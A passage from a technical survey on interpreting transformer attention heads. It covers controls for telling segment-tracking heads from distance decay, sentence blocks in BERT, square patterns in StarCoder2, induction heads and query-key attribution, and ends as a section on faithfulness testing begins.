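A query 250 tokens into its segment keeps 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%, of its attention inside the segment, while a query 10 tokens in keeps about 10%. The average over all queries in a 300-token segment is 68%. This head doesn't track paragraphs, even though a report that 68% of its attention stays within the paragraph would suggest that it does.

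A head that tracks the segment keeps most of its attention inside in both cases. The table starts from the same decay and then reduces the weight of every token before the boundary:

| Query's position in its segment | Distance only | Weights across the boundary halved | Weights across the boundary cut to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens in | 92% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 50 tokens in | 39% | 56% | 98% |
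| 10 tokens in | 10% | 17% | 91% |

The three heads are easy to tell apart near the start of a segment but hard to distinguish late in it. An average over long segments consists mostly of late queries, so the inspector should report early queries separately. The first segment of the text is useless for this test because the causal mask keeps all attention from its queries within that segment. The inspector should also remove attention to the first token before testing, since it counts as attention to another segment for every query in a later segment.

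Comparing the weights on either side of the boundary gives a second check. With distance decay alone, the last token of the previous segment gets 99% as much weight as the first token of the current one. In a head that tracks segments, the weight drops suddenly at the boundary. Single texts are noisy, so it helps to line up many boundaries and average the weights around them.

### Comparing tokens at the same distance

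A more general method is to average a head's attention weights at each distance, then subtract from each weight the average for its distance. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this method on GPT-2-style models they had trained on strings from artificial grammars. The strings were hundreds of symbols long, and most of the grammars used only three symbols, with no punctuation to mark where a grammatical unit ended.

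Before the subtraction, distance explained most of the attention. The remaining attention was highest at the last symbol of a unit and fell off quickly on either side. Queries at the end of one unit also attended more to the nearest earlier ends of other units. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this second pattern might mean nothing without the subtraction, because a head that attends mostly to nearby tokens will attend most to the nearest example of anything. The models had evidently learned to find boundaries without separators, although the pattern was isolated points at the ends of units, not filled blocks.

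After subtracting the average weight at each distance, it is best to report the difference between pairs within a sentence and pairs across a boundary, because the value for either kind alone depends on how many pairs at that distance share a sentence. Suppose a text has ten-token sentences, and a head gives 0.1 to each token of the current sentence up to the query and the rest to the first token of the text. At a distance of five tokens, half of all pairs are in the same sentence, so the average weight is 0.05. After subtraction, pairs within a sentence have +0.05 and pairs across a boundary have −0.05. At a distance of one token, 90% of pairs are in the same sentence, and the values are +0.01 and −0.09. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, since the head applies the same weights at both distances, but an inspector who looked only at pairs within sentences would find an effect five times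 as large at the longer distance.

Pooling token pairs from a wide range of distances can reverse a result. Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, tested whether small transformers give less attention to tokens in another paragraph. On Wikipedia text, they did so at every distance from 1 to 256 tokens, in every training run. But when Xiang pooled those distances, the models seemed to give more attention across the boundary.

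The pairs that crossed a boundary were 184.5 tokens apart on average, and the pairs within a paragraph 167.0. Xiang had already subtracted a fitted exponential decay, but the fit evidently predicted too little attention at longer distances, where more of the crossing pairs were. The subtraction therefore left too much attention for those pairs, which outweighed the real effect. In a collection of Python code, where the two averages differed by only 0.4 tokens, this error hardly affected the pooled result. Xiang therefore compared pairs at exactly the same distance, ignored any comparison with fewer than 2,000 pairs, and then averaged the results.

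### Three controls

If a head attends differently across a boundary than within a block at the same token distance, it may be responding to the full stop or line break, to a change of subject, or to something else that tends to change at the same place. Three changes to the input help to separate these possible causes.

The first test is to **move the boundary** and keep the words. "The shop closed on Monday. The staff went home." becomes "The shop closed. On Monday the staff went home." Only the full stop and the capital letters change, but "on Monday" now belongs to the second sentence. If the head follows sentences, "home" should attend to "Monday" much more in the second version. Distance decay alone would make almost no difference, because the two words are only one token closer.

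The second is to **shuffle the segments**. This works well for blocks between segments, such as the attention from a question to one paragraph. The block should move with the paragraph if the head responds to the paragraph's content or wording, and stay in place if it responds to position. Reordering is a poor test of blocks within a segment, because a band along the diagonal fills the segments equally well in any order. A better test for these blocks is to alternate sentences from two unrelated texts. A head that follows the subject should then skip every other sentence.

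The third is to **feed the model random tokens**. Replacing every token shows whether the pattern depends on real text. Replacing the words but keeping the full stops and line breaks shows whether those separators are enough to produce it.

The expected results are:

| Change to the input | Distance decay only | Head follows separators | Head follows subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a full stop | No edge moves | The edge moves with the full stop | The edge stays with the change of subject |
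| Alternate sentences from two texts | The band stays | Each sentence has its own block | Attention skips to sentences on the same subject |
| Random words, real separators | The band stays | The blocks stay | The blocks disappear |

Before running any of these tests, an inspector can use Vig and Belinkov's variability score to discard heads whose attention depends on position. The score is low for heads whose maps hardly change between texts and high for heads that respond to content. A high score doesn't show which content a head responds to, so a head that follows sentences and a head that attends to repeated names could both pass.

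### What the controls have found

In an ordinary model, moving a boundary always means changing or moving a token. Xiang avoided this by training eight-layer models with a modified RoPE, in which separate channels encode the paragraph, sentence and token numbers. The paragraph number can then change while the text stays the same. In "This is what I love. You are the reason", giving the second sentence its own paragraph number reduced the attention from "You" to the first sentence.

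Across Wikipedia text, web pages and Python code, such a fake boundary had 1.06 to 1.52 times the average effect of a real one. This scale gives the size of the effect but not its direction, and the paper's descriptions of the direction conflict. The comparison at equal distances is clearer, with lower attention across paragraph boundaries in all three collections.

Xiang also trained a control model whose paragraph numbers were random. Its boundaries were as frequent as real ones but changed at every training step. If the paper's logarithms are natural, the largest reductions in attention were:

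| Text | Real paragraph numbers | Random paragraph numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 54% | 21% |
| Wikipedia | 38% | 20% |
| Web pages | 26% | 28% |

Attention therefore fell even when the numbers were unrelated to the text. The real paragraphs had a clearly larger effect in code and Wikipedia text, but not in web pages. Any study of boundaries needs this kind of comparison. In an ordinary model, the inspector can place the same number of boundaries at random and repeat the measurement.

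The results don't apply to ordinary language models, which receive no paragraph numbers. Xiang's models with standard RoPE contained only weak information about paragraphs. A simple classifier that used their residual stream to detect whether a new paragraph had just begun had a balanced accuracy of 60% to 69%, where guessing gives 50%. When the models received real paragraph numbers, the accuracy reached 95% on code.

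Yi, Zeng and colleagues (*Attention Basin*, 2025) removed the boundaries between documents instead of moving them. They gave ten models prompts with several documents followed by a question, and found that the question attended most to the first and last documents. The pattern disappeared when they removed labels such as "Document [1]", all punctuation and all capital letters. Position alone can't explain the pattern, because the documents' words stayed in the same order.

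Yi and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the documents as a set and favour those at the beginning and end. Their test does not fully support this, because punctuation and line breaks are often attention sinks, and deleting them may simply have removed the tokens that attracted the attention. Deleting the labels, the punctuation and the capitals separately would have shown which mattered.

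They also tried all six orders of two relevant documents and one irrelevant one. Answers were more accurate in the orders where the relevant documents received the most attention. Reordering changes both a document's position and the attention it receives, so the result doesn't show that the attention caused the better answers.

Blocks can also come from repeated tokens. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that reads sequences of zeros and ones. Its maps have block-like regions, which the paper traces partly to the input having only two symbols. Neighbouring positions have similar position vectors, so much of the remaining variation in attention depends on whether a token is 0 or 1. This sketch shows an invented head in which each token attends to earlier tokens of the same kind:

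```
     1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1
1    #
1    # #
1    # # #
0    . . . #
0    . . . # #
1    # # # . . #
1    # # # . . # #
1    # # # . . # # #
```

The head only matches symbols, although the map seems to show three segments, with the third attending to the first. Tables, lists and indented code contain similar runs of repeated tokens. Scattering those tokens across the text would break up the blocks even if the segment boundaries stayed in place.

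### Sentence blocks in BERT

The block class that Kovaleva and colleagues described in 2019 matched the sentence pairs in BERT's input. *Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model* (2020) also found the pattern in a BERT model that received many sequences at once, divided by separator tokens. Some heads attended within sequences, while others attended between them. The only evidence is the set of attention maps for one randomly chosen example.

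A block in BERT's upper layers may not mean that information stays within a sentence, because information mixes from layer to layer. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, therefore traced each head's output back to the original input. For every input token, they calculated how much a tiny change to its vector would alter the output, and divided this by the total for all tokens. This gives a map of contributions with the same shape as the attention map.

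The method was first checked on the vectors that enter the head's own layer. Their contributions agreed closely with the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. Contributions from the original tokens agreed much less. The correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

In the individual examples that Pascual and colleagues examined, the vertical and diagonal patterns faded in the contribution maps, but the blocks remained visible up to layer 4. If every layer mixes information only within a sentence, each token still contains information only from its own sentence after any number of layers, so the blocks persist. Diagonals fade because each layer spreads the information a little further. Vertical stripes fade because the separator tokens already contain information from the whole input by the time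 later heads attend to them.

The persistence of the blocks is good evidence that BERT's first layers mostly combine information within each sentence, but it doesn't show how the heads distinguish the two sentences. BERT receives separator tokens and adds to each token a vector marking its sentence, so the heads could follow these labels without using the meaning of the words. Swapping the labels while keeping the words would test this, much as Xiang did with paragraph numbers. The inputs were also short, with a median of 34 tokens for both sentences together, and Pascual and colleagues judged the blocks by eye without correcting for distance.

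Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, looked for sentence structure in the outputs of BERT's attention heads. For each head, they calculated the dot product of every pair of output vectors from a text's 128 tokens. In the first layers, high values were spread over the whole text. In the middle layers they were close to the diagonal, and in the last layers they were between tokens in the same sentence.

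Each text had about three or four sentences, so Halevi and colleagues expected about 33% of similar pairs to fall within one sentence by chance. The heads exceeded this, which they attribute to learning and not to statistics. But 33% is the right baseline only if pairs are chosen without regard to distance. They found that similar pairs in the last layer were mostly close together, and close pairs are more likely to share a sentence. In a text of 40-token sentences, 75% of pairs that are ten tokens apart belong to the same sentence. A preference for short distances could therefore explain much or all of the excess.

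Similar outputs also don't mean that two tokens attend to each other. In the last layer, most heads attended to full stops and commas. If all the tokens of a sentence attend to the same full stop, they receive nearly the same value vector and produce similar outputs. The similarity map then has a block, while the attention map has a stripe. Halevi and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since they used the columns with the most attention to mark the regions of similar outputs. The outputs would still depend on sentence structure, but through the punctuation.

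### Square structures in code models

Katzy and colleagues ran the largest search for such shapes, on StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They trained an image model, AP-MAE (Attention Pattern Masked Autoencoder), to learn the shapes from examples. Earlier searches mostly relied on inspection by eye or on fixed rules for known shapes, which can miss new ones.

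They took Java files that were not in StarCoder2's training data and cut each input to 256 tokens. AP-MAE treats the resulting attention map as a greyscale picture, divides it into patches of 32 by 32 weights, and discards those above the diagonal. It was trained to reconstruct maps in which half of the patches were hidden, and to do this well it had to learn how one part of a map predicts another. After training on 72 million maps, it could summarise any map as 512 numbers.

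The maps needed a logarithmic scale because a few tokens receive most of the attention. On the original scale, errors on those few weights would outweigh errors on all the others. A weight of 0.9 is 900 times as large as one of 0.001, but their natural logarithms are −0.1 and −6.9. Taking logarithms therefore makes differences among the small weights count too, while keeping the weights in the same order. An otherwise identical model without the logarithmic scale produced corrupted patches.

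Katzy and colleagues then collected maps for 11 tasks. In nine of them, StarCoder2 had to fill in an element such as a variable name, a number, an operator, a closing bracket or the end of a line. Another task hid a random stretch of code, and the last consisted of random tokens. With 10,000 inputs per task, each head produced about 110,000 maps. A clustering program reduced the 512 numbers to eight, then grouped each head's maps separately.

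Some of the groups contained squares with bright diagonals, which varied in size and number. These squares were the structures that did not appear on random tokens. If the examples are representative, this rules out purely positional causes such as distance decay, because they would have produced the squares on random tokens too.

The comparison with random tokens doesn't show what the squares follow. The random tokens removed the line breaks, indentation, brackets and repeated names along with the meaning of the code, and any of these could produce squares. Katzy and colleagues don't report whether the edges of the squares matched the edges of statements or methods. They also compared examples by eye and didn't count the squares in real code or random tokens. Counting them would have been difficult, because AP-MAE compares whole maps and puts large and small squares in different groups.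 They suggest using a different kind of image model to search for squares directly.

### What the code maps predicted

Katzy and colleagues next tested whether they could use the maps to predict if StarCoder2's answer was correct. They gave a classifier only the group that each head's map belonged to. Half of the collected answers were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was between 55% and 60% for variable names, true-or-false values and text strings, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model.

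The maps therefore contain some information about correctness. But the classifier used all the groups, so the result doesn't show whether squares in particular contain this information. The classifier may also have detected which pieces of code were easier to complete. A classifier that used simple features of the code, such as line length or the number of repeated names, would have been a useful comparison.

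Finally, they set the output of some heads to zero, choosing them by how strongly each had influenced the classifier. They then tested the model on 1,000 cases it had answered correctly and 1,000 it had answered wrongly. Removing a few influential heads increased the number of correct answers. For line endings, the largest model gained up to 271 correct answers overall, the 13.6% improvement that the paper reports. For text strings, the best gain was 112, in the smallest model.

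Removing more heads made performance collapse until every answer was wrong. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after removing 100 to 200 heads for text strings and 200 to 400 for line endings. Removing heads at random caused a gradual decline instead.

The 13.6% gain overstates the improvement a programmer would see, because half of the test consisted of known errors. Suppose the change corrected 350 of the 1,000 wrong answers and spoiled 79 of the 1,000 correct ones, for a net gain of 271 out of 2,000. A model that is normally right 80% of the time would then improve by only 0.7 percentage points. The 13.6% is also the best result from trying many different numbers of removed heads.

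The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because accuracy rose whether the removed heads had patterns associated with correct answers or with wrong ones. If the heads associated with correct answers had been helping the model, removing them should have lowered accuracy. The classifier was evidently good at finding heads that affect accuracy, but its scores didn't show whether a head helped or hurt.

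Katzy and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms in the model compete to produce an answer, so that removing a few heads would settle the competition, while removing many would destroy the last working mechanism. They say this needs more research. They do not explain why the classifier did worse on true-or-false operators and closing brackets. Since all the inputs were Java code of exactly 256 tokens, it is unknown whether the squares would look the same in longer files or ordinary prose.

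### Blocks that follow similar data

The clearest evidence that blocks can depend on content comes from an experiment on lists of numbers. Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of data points and asked it to sort them into a given number of clusters. They averaged attention over all heads in a layer and over all tokens of each pair of points. In the middle layers, points attended more to earlier points from the same cluster, which produced blocks.

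To measure how well the blocks matched the true clusters, they used spectral clustering, a method that groups items from a table of their similarities. Before clustering, they corrected for the causal mask by multiplying each row by the number of points it could attend to. The resulting clusters were 85% accurate, compared with 74% for the model's written answers.

The 85% comes from the best layer, which Wang and colleagues chose by comparing the results with the true clusters. They also give results for a fixed layer, number 23 counting from 0. The two headline figures match the averages for two clusters of nearly normally distributed points with one to three coordinates. Averaging the other results in the same way gives:

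| Method | Nearly normal data | Data with many extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 85% | 73% |
| Attention, layer 23 | 84% | 69% |
| The model's written answer | 74% | 67% |

Fixing the layer shrinks the lead over the written answer from 10 percentage points to 2 on the harder data. All these figures also have a high baseline, because the score uses whichever naming of the clusters fits best. Random labels for 30 data points would be about 57% accurate.

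Position may have contributed to the blocks. Wang and colleagues don't say whether points from the same cluster were next to each other in the prompt. If they were, distance decay would also have produced blocks. But position alone would give about the same accuracy for both kinds of data, and the accuracy in layer 23 was 15 points higher when the clusters were easier to separate, so the attention must have depended on the numbers themselves. The paper tests the effect of order only on written answers. Repeating the attention measurement with the points in random order would show how much of the accuracy remains.

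The model apparently made little use of these blocks in its answers. They appeared where data points attended to each other, but not where the model attended to the data while writing the cluster labels. After the model was trained on about 100,000 clustering problems, blocks also appeared in its attention from the labels to the data. Its written answers on the nearly normal data then reached 97%, compared with 91% from the best layer's attention.

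## Working out what a head does from where it attends

An attention map shows which tokens a head reads, but two heads with the same map can do opposite things with what they read. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that attend mostly to the query's own token and write the negative of information already stored there, which would delete it from the residual stream. A head with the same diagonal map could instead strengthen that information. To find out what a head does, we need to know what makes it attend to a token and what it writes as a result.

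### The two halves of a head

Let W_Q, W_K and W_V be the matrices behind a head's queries, keys and values, and W_O the one that produces its output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices always act in pairs. Let x_t be the residual-stream vector at the query token and x_i the one at a key token. Leaving out scaling and RoPE, the score is

score(t, i) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_i,  with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

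and the head adds the following vector at the query token:

Σ A(t, i) W_OV x_i,  with W_OV = W_O W_V

Here A(t, i) is the attention weight, and the sum runs over all key tokens. The attention weight is the only link between the query-key half, which determines where the head attends, and the output-value half, which determines what it passes on.

To study the second half alone, one can run a model, save all its attention maps, and run it again on a changed input with those maps held fixed. Because the heads still attend to the same positions, the change affects only what they pass on.

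The query token affects how much a head passes on from a key token, but not what it passes on. This can cause errors that no attention map would show. Suppose a head helps a one-layer model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending back to "keep". Whenever it attends there, it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", so it also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

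They also checked the output-value half for signs of copying, where attending to a token raises the probability that the same token comes next. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied significantly. The measure uses the eigenvalues of the combined matrices, and they caution that it doesn't prove copying.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a passage that has occurred before. It attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and raises the probability that this token comes next. These heads are a standard example in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses them as a case study in three chapters.

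The sketch shows the map of an ideal induction head on four words repeated once:

```
      fig owl tin cup fig owl tin cup
fig    #
owl    #   .
tin    #   .   .
cup    #   .   .   .
fig    .   #   .   .   .
owl    .   .   #   .   .   .
tin    .   .   .   #   .   .   .
cup    .   .   .   .   #   .   .   .
```

The tokens in the first four rows have no earlier copies to match, so the head attends to the first token. The second "fig" attends to "owl", the word that followed the first "fig". The two passages are four tokens apart, but the line is three steps below the main diagonal because the head attends to the token after the match. If a head attended to earlier copies of the query token, its line would be four steps below.

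A positional head that always attends three tokens back could produce the same map on this text as an induction head. Repeating a passage of a different length distinguishes the two, because the line moves only for an induction head.

An induction head can't find the right token alone. In the simplest version, it works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer:

1. At the first "owl", the previous-token head reads "fig" and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "fig".
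2. In a later layer, the second "fig" produces a query that matches any position preceded by "fig".
3. The key at the first "owl" contains that information, so it gets a high score.
4. The output-value half copies "owl" and raises its probability as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output changes another head's keys. To test their account, they gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the right ones. A later correction to the paper added that two of these heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

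Neither map shows that the two heads work together. The previous-token head's map has a thin local line that seems to involve only neighbouring words, but the head's output makes a long-range match possible. The induction head's map shows a link from "fig" to "owl", but not how "owl" came to match. Anyone who dismissed the local head as trivial would miss half of the mechanism.

Induction heads are easy to find with the induction score, which is a head's average attention over all pairs of tokens that fit the induction pattern. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a public website that lists this score and others for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Lin and Chanin sorted the heads of a small Qwen3.5 model by induction score and found one that follows the repeated species name "Glenea anticepunctata". But the score counts only exact repetitions,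 so it can be low for a head that matches words by sound or meaning.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Finding such matches requires taking the score apart. Researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a very long list. A feature is a direction in the vector space that stands for a recognisable property, such as "this token is a first name". Because a score multiplies one vector by another, it splits into one term for each pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula, here with simpler labels:

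score = Σ_a Σ_b z_a z_b s_ab + bias terms

Here z_a is the strength of feature a at the query token, and z_b is the strength of feature b at the key token. The factor s_ab comes from the head's weights alone and measures how well the two features match in that head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues call this method query-key attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They add terms for whatever the autoencoder missed, so that the total equals the actual score.

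One of their examples mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". The query token is the second "Mary" and the key token is "Sue". With invented numbers, the terms might be:

| | Key feature: "token after Mary" | Key feature: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| **Query feature: "Mary"** | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| **Query feature: "name of an aunt or uncle"** | 0.2 | 1.2 |

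With a bias term of 0.5, the score would be 5.9. The real example also had two strong pairs and weak cross terms, so the heads matched the tokens in two independent ways, by exact word and by kind of name. The bias terms also favoured name tokens in general.

Softmax compares scores across the whole text, so the largest term doesn't necessarily explain why the head attends to a particular token. If the same pair of features added 1.2 to every key token's score, the attention weights wouldn't change. An inspector should therefore compare the terms for that token with those for its closest rivals. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the rivals that matter. RoPE complicates this further by making the match between two features depend on the distance between the tokens.

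Query-key attribution can show that an apparently local link depends on meaning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended from "yellow" to "banana". When the question named red instead, a different set, the discordance heads, attended from "red" to "banana". The banana and yellow features raised the attention score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, and the banana and red features did the reverse. The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones in the same way. If tested only on true statements, a concordance head's map would show attention to a word two places back, but not that the head compares the two words.

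Lee, Belinkov and colleagues split attention scores without a feature list in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). They choose a property, such as belonging to the category a question asks about, and collect queries, keys that match them on that property, and keys that don't, keeping everything else equal. They multiply each query by each type of key to get a table of products, average the tables for each type, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting table contains only what the match contributes, and standard matrix methods give the directions in the queries and keys that carry this contribution.

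Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads trained to match tokens on two hidden properties. It recovered the correct number of dimensions for each property when both fitted into the head's queries and keys. When they didn't fit, the head stored them in shared dimensions and the method could not separate them. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, it found directions for semantic categories and measured the share of the score left unexplained. The method can find only properties the researcher has thought of, whereas an autoencoder may find unexpected ones.

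### A head that matches by rhyme

HeadVis is a viewer that combines these methods with attention maps from many texts. For each head, it shows texts that activate the head, the tokens the head attends to most, and the feature pairs that contribute to any single attention link. Luger and colleagues published it in May 2026 with studies of four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

The easiest of the four is an induction head. Some of its maps showed ordinary repetition, but in a poem the second token of "gleam" attended strongly to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The head had matched the rhyme instead of the word. The strongest pair of features joined a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

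The output-value half worked exactly as in literal induction. It read a line break and raised the probability of a line break, a sensible prediction after a rhyming word. So only the query-key half of this head is flexible. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, first items of different lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Induction heads in early layers mostly repeated exact tokens, while those in middle layers made these looser matches.

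In a heat map, the rhyme head's attention to line breaks could easily be mistaken for an attention sink. A sink attracts attention from queries of every kind, whereas in the rhyme head "gleam" should attend to a line break only if a suitable rhyme comes before it.

### An early head with three jobs

The second head came from an earlier study of how the model places line breaks. That study found that the head attends from one line break to the previous one and so helps compute the width of a line. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also joins the parts of split words and split years, such as "1" and "776".

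A mean distance would describe this head badly. Links within years span one token and links within split words are usually as short, but links between line breaks span a whole line, so the head's locality score would depend on whether the test texts contained line breaks.

To check whether the three behaviours were distinct inside the head, Luger and colleagues collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head wrote the most. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the years, words and line breaks formed separate clusters. This is good evidence that the behaviours are distinct, but not proof, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the score. Most of the examples they browsed fitted one of the three behaviours.

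Luger and colleagues put one year after another into a fixed sentence and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They give no reason for the cutoff. Earlier evidence had suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999, because the tokenizer splits them in the same way and the feature pairs in individual examples joined the token "1" with a particular three-digit ending. Attention maps of examples chosen for strong attention could not have revealed the cutoff, because 1987 and later years would have been missing from those examples.

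### A head that selects relevant content

The third head was known for answering multiple-choice questions. When the model had to name the year the Second World War ended, the head attended to the option containing 1945 and copied its letter. The attention score came mainly from a "correct answer" feature on the key side.

The ordinary texts that activated the head most strongly included a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it when the model was about to repeat it. "Answer selection" therefore describes only one of the head's uses.

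The head might have one broad job or many narrow ones with the same structure, and neither PCA nor the feature pairs showed which. In PCA, the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. The feature pairs looked similar in structure but were entirely separate, and the query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment.

Luger and colleagues next converted the "correct answer" feature into a key and looked for other features with similar keys. The closest matches also marked relevant content, but not only in multiple-choice questions. These features were almost at right angles to each other in the residual stream, so the head's weights had made their keys similar. In the head with three jobs, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

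Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the third head has a single job. The similar keys support this, because they mean the head treats different kinds of relevance alike. But the team examined only a handful of examples and hasn't described the job precisely enough to test the guess. "Attends to relevant content" fits almost any sensible attention pattern, so very few examples could contradict it.

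### A head that attends to the item that doesn't belong

For the fourth head, the lists of most-attended tokens contained mainly places, with some people and teams. One text contradicted the obvious guess that the head links related names. The head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing with the Nets. In sentences written to test the guess, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of to Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

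Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in the same country when one was actually in another. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The query and key vectors show how the head does this. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the averages to remove what all countries or all cities have in common. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47 on average, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities. A country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign.

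The head lowers the scores of the matching cities, and softmax shifts the weight they lose to the foreign one, so the head doesn't need to detect that the city is foreign. If the vectors were long enough to multiply these similarities by 5, the four matching cities would each score −2.35 and the foreign one 0.05. The foreign city would then get 73% of the weight shared among the five.

Luger and colleagues call this "same-set suppression". The constructed sentences are strong evidence that it exists, but it explains only part of what the head does. In ordinary text, some strong examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out.

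### Why the head attended to "a"

The fourth head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. In query-key attribution, the strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature at the word "a" on the key side.

The text described a trip to Zambia, and the only earlier token related to the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues ranked the model's heads by how strongly they linked "a" and "chikumbuso", and found a head in an earlier layer that attended between them. Its output-value half wrote the same Zambia features that the later head read. This is K-composition, as in an induction head, but harder to notice because the word "a" has no connection with Zambia.

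Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" made the country at the query belong with the information at "a", and attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia, it was 0.10. Both results fit same-set suppression.

The size of the drop overstates the effect, though. When the other 51 African countries were substituted for "Ivory Coast", the median attention was 0.27, so a typical replacement caused about three quarters of the full drop without matching Zambia. The fair comparison is between 0.27 and 0.08, which still shows suppression, but most of the original 0.87 came from something particular to "Ivory Coast" or its tokens.

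Information moved by earlier heads can also change what a local pattern means. As the rollout example showed, previous-token heads in two successive layers can carry information two tokens, although neither map has a link of that length. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why heads that attend exactly two tokens back are rare. Such chains contributed little to the output of their two-layer model, but they expected chains to matter more in larger models. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods to identify the features that a model writes into tokens and that later heads read, which would make cases like the one at "a" easier to find.

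### How to study an unfamiliar head

It helps to start with ordinary text, because prompts written for one task show only the part of a head's behaviour that the task requires. The texts that activate a head most strongly are also a biased sample, so the released version of HeadVis sorts texts into ten groups by how strongly they activate the head and takes examples from each. When it looks for the largest weight in a text, it leaves out the first row and column of the attention map, because an attention sink there could put almost any text into the top group.

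A rule describing what a head does should be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. Almost any result would fit "This head handles years". But "This head attends from the last three digits of any year from 1000 to 1999 to the first digit" makes a prediction for each of a thousand years, and a short program can check them all.

The inspector should change one item at a time in the constructed sentences and include cases where the rule predicts no attention. Replacements also need a baseline, as the African countries show. After a successful test, the inspector should return to the ordinary texts and count how many the rule explains, because a rule can be right in nearly all constructed sentences and still cover only a small part of what the head does.

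**It helps to check what information is at the attended position**, especially when the attended token seems irrelevant. Full attribution requires a trained feature dictionary, which many models lack, but changing the input is a simpler test. If the Zambia explanation is correct, replacing "chikumbuso" with the name of a charity from another country should change the attention weight from "Ivory" to "a", even though those two tokens stay the same.

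Attention patterns can help us work out what a head does, but we need interventions such as ablation to find out whether the model's answer depends on that head.

### Obstacles to a complete account

Luger and colleagues would like to break a whole attention layer down into units that each do one understandable thing. They don't yet know what such units look like, so they study heads as a substitute. (In December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining models to work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months.)

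A head can have several unrelated jobs, which makes it harder to work out what it does from where it attends. It can keep these jobs separate by writing in different directions, whereas a single neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers can't separate its uses without input from other neurons. A convincing test would be to build three heads that each do one of the line-width head's jobs and together reproduce its output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't done it.

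The opposite problem is a job spread over several heads, none of which can be understood alone. Luger and colleagues suspect that such jobs exist, though they have no confirmed example in a real language model. Heads that each do a recognisable part of a task don't count, and neither do backup heads. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to stop the model from completing "Aunt Sally". They attribute this to later heads taking over when earlier ones stopped attending.

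What some heads do may also be too complex to describe with a short list of feature pairs. An induction head can copy almost any token, which is easy to state in words but involves a separate output direction for each kind of content. Existing methods for breaking down attention layers assign one output direction to each unit, so they split the copying among many units. The relevant-content head may present the same difficulty.

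Finally, studying one link at a time misses rules that depend on competition between tokens. A head can attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. The apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B appears to work this way, with the start token as the fallback. Luger and colleagues don't know how common such rules are, because they have so far examined only single pairs of query and key tokens.

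## Testing whether the attended text affects the output

An attention map is a faithful explanation of a model's answer if it matches what caused the answer. A plausible explanation only has to make sense to people. A map that highlights the word "waste" in a negative film review is plausible, but the model may have relied on other words.

The statement that a model used a token because a head attended to it combines three claims:

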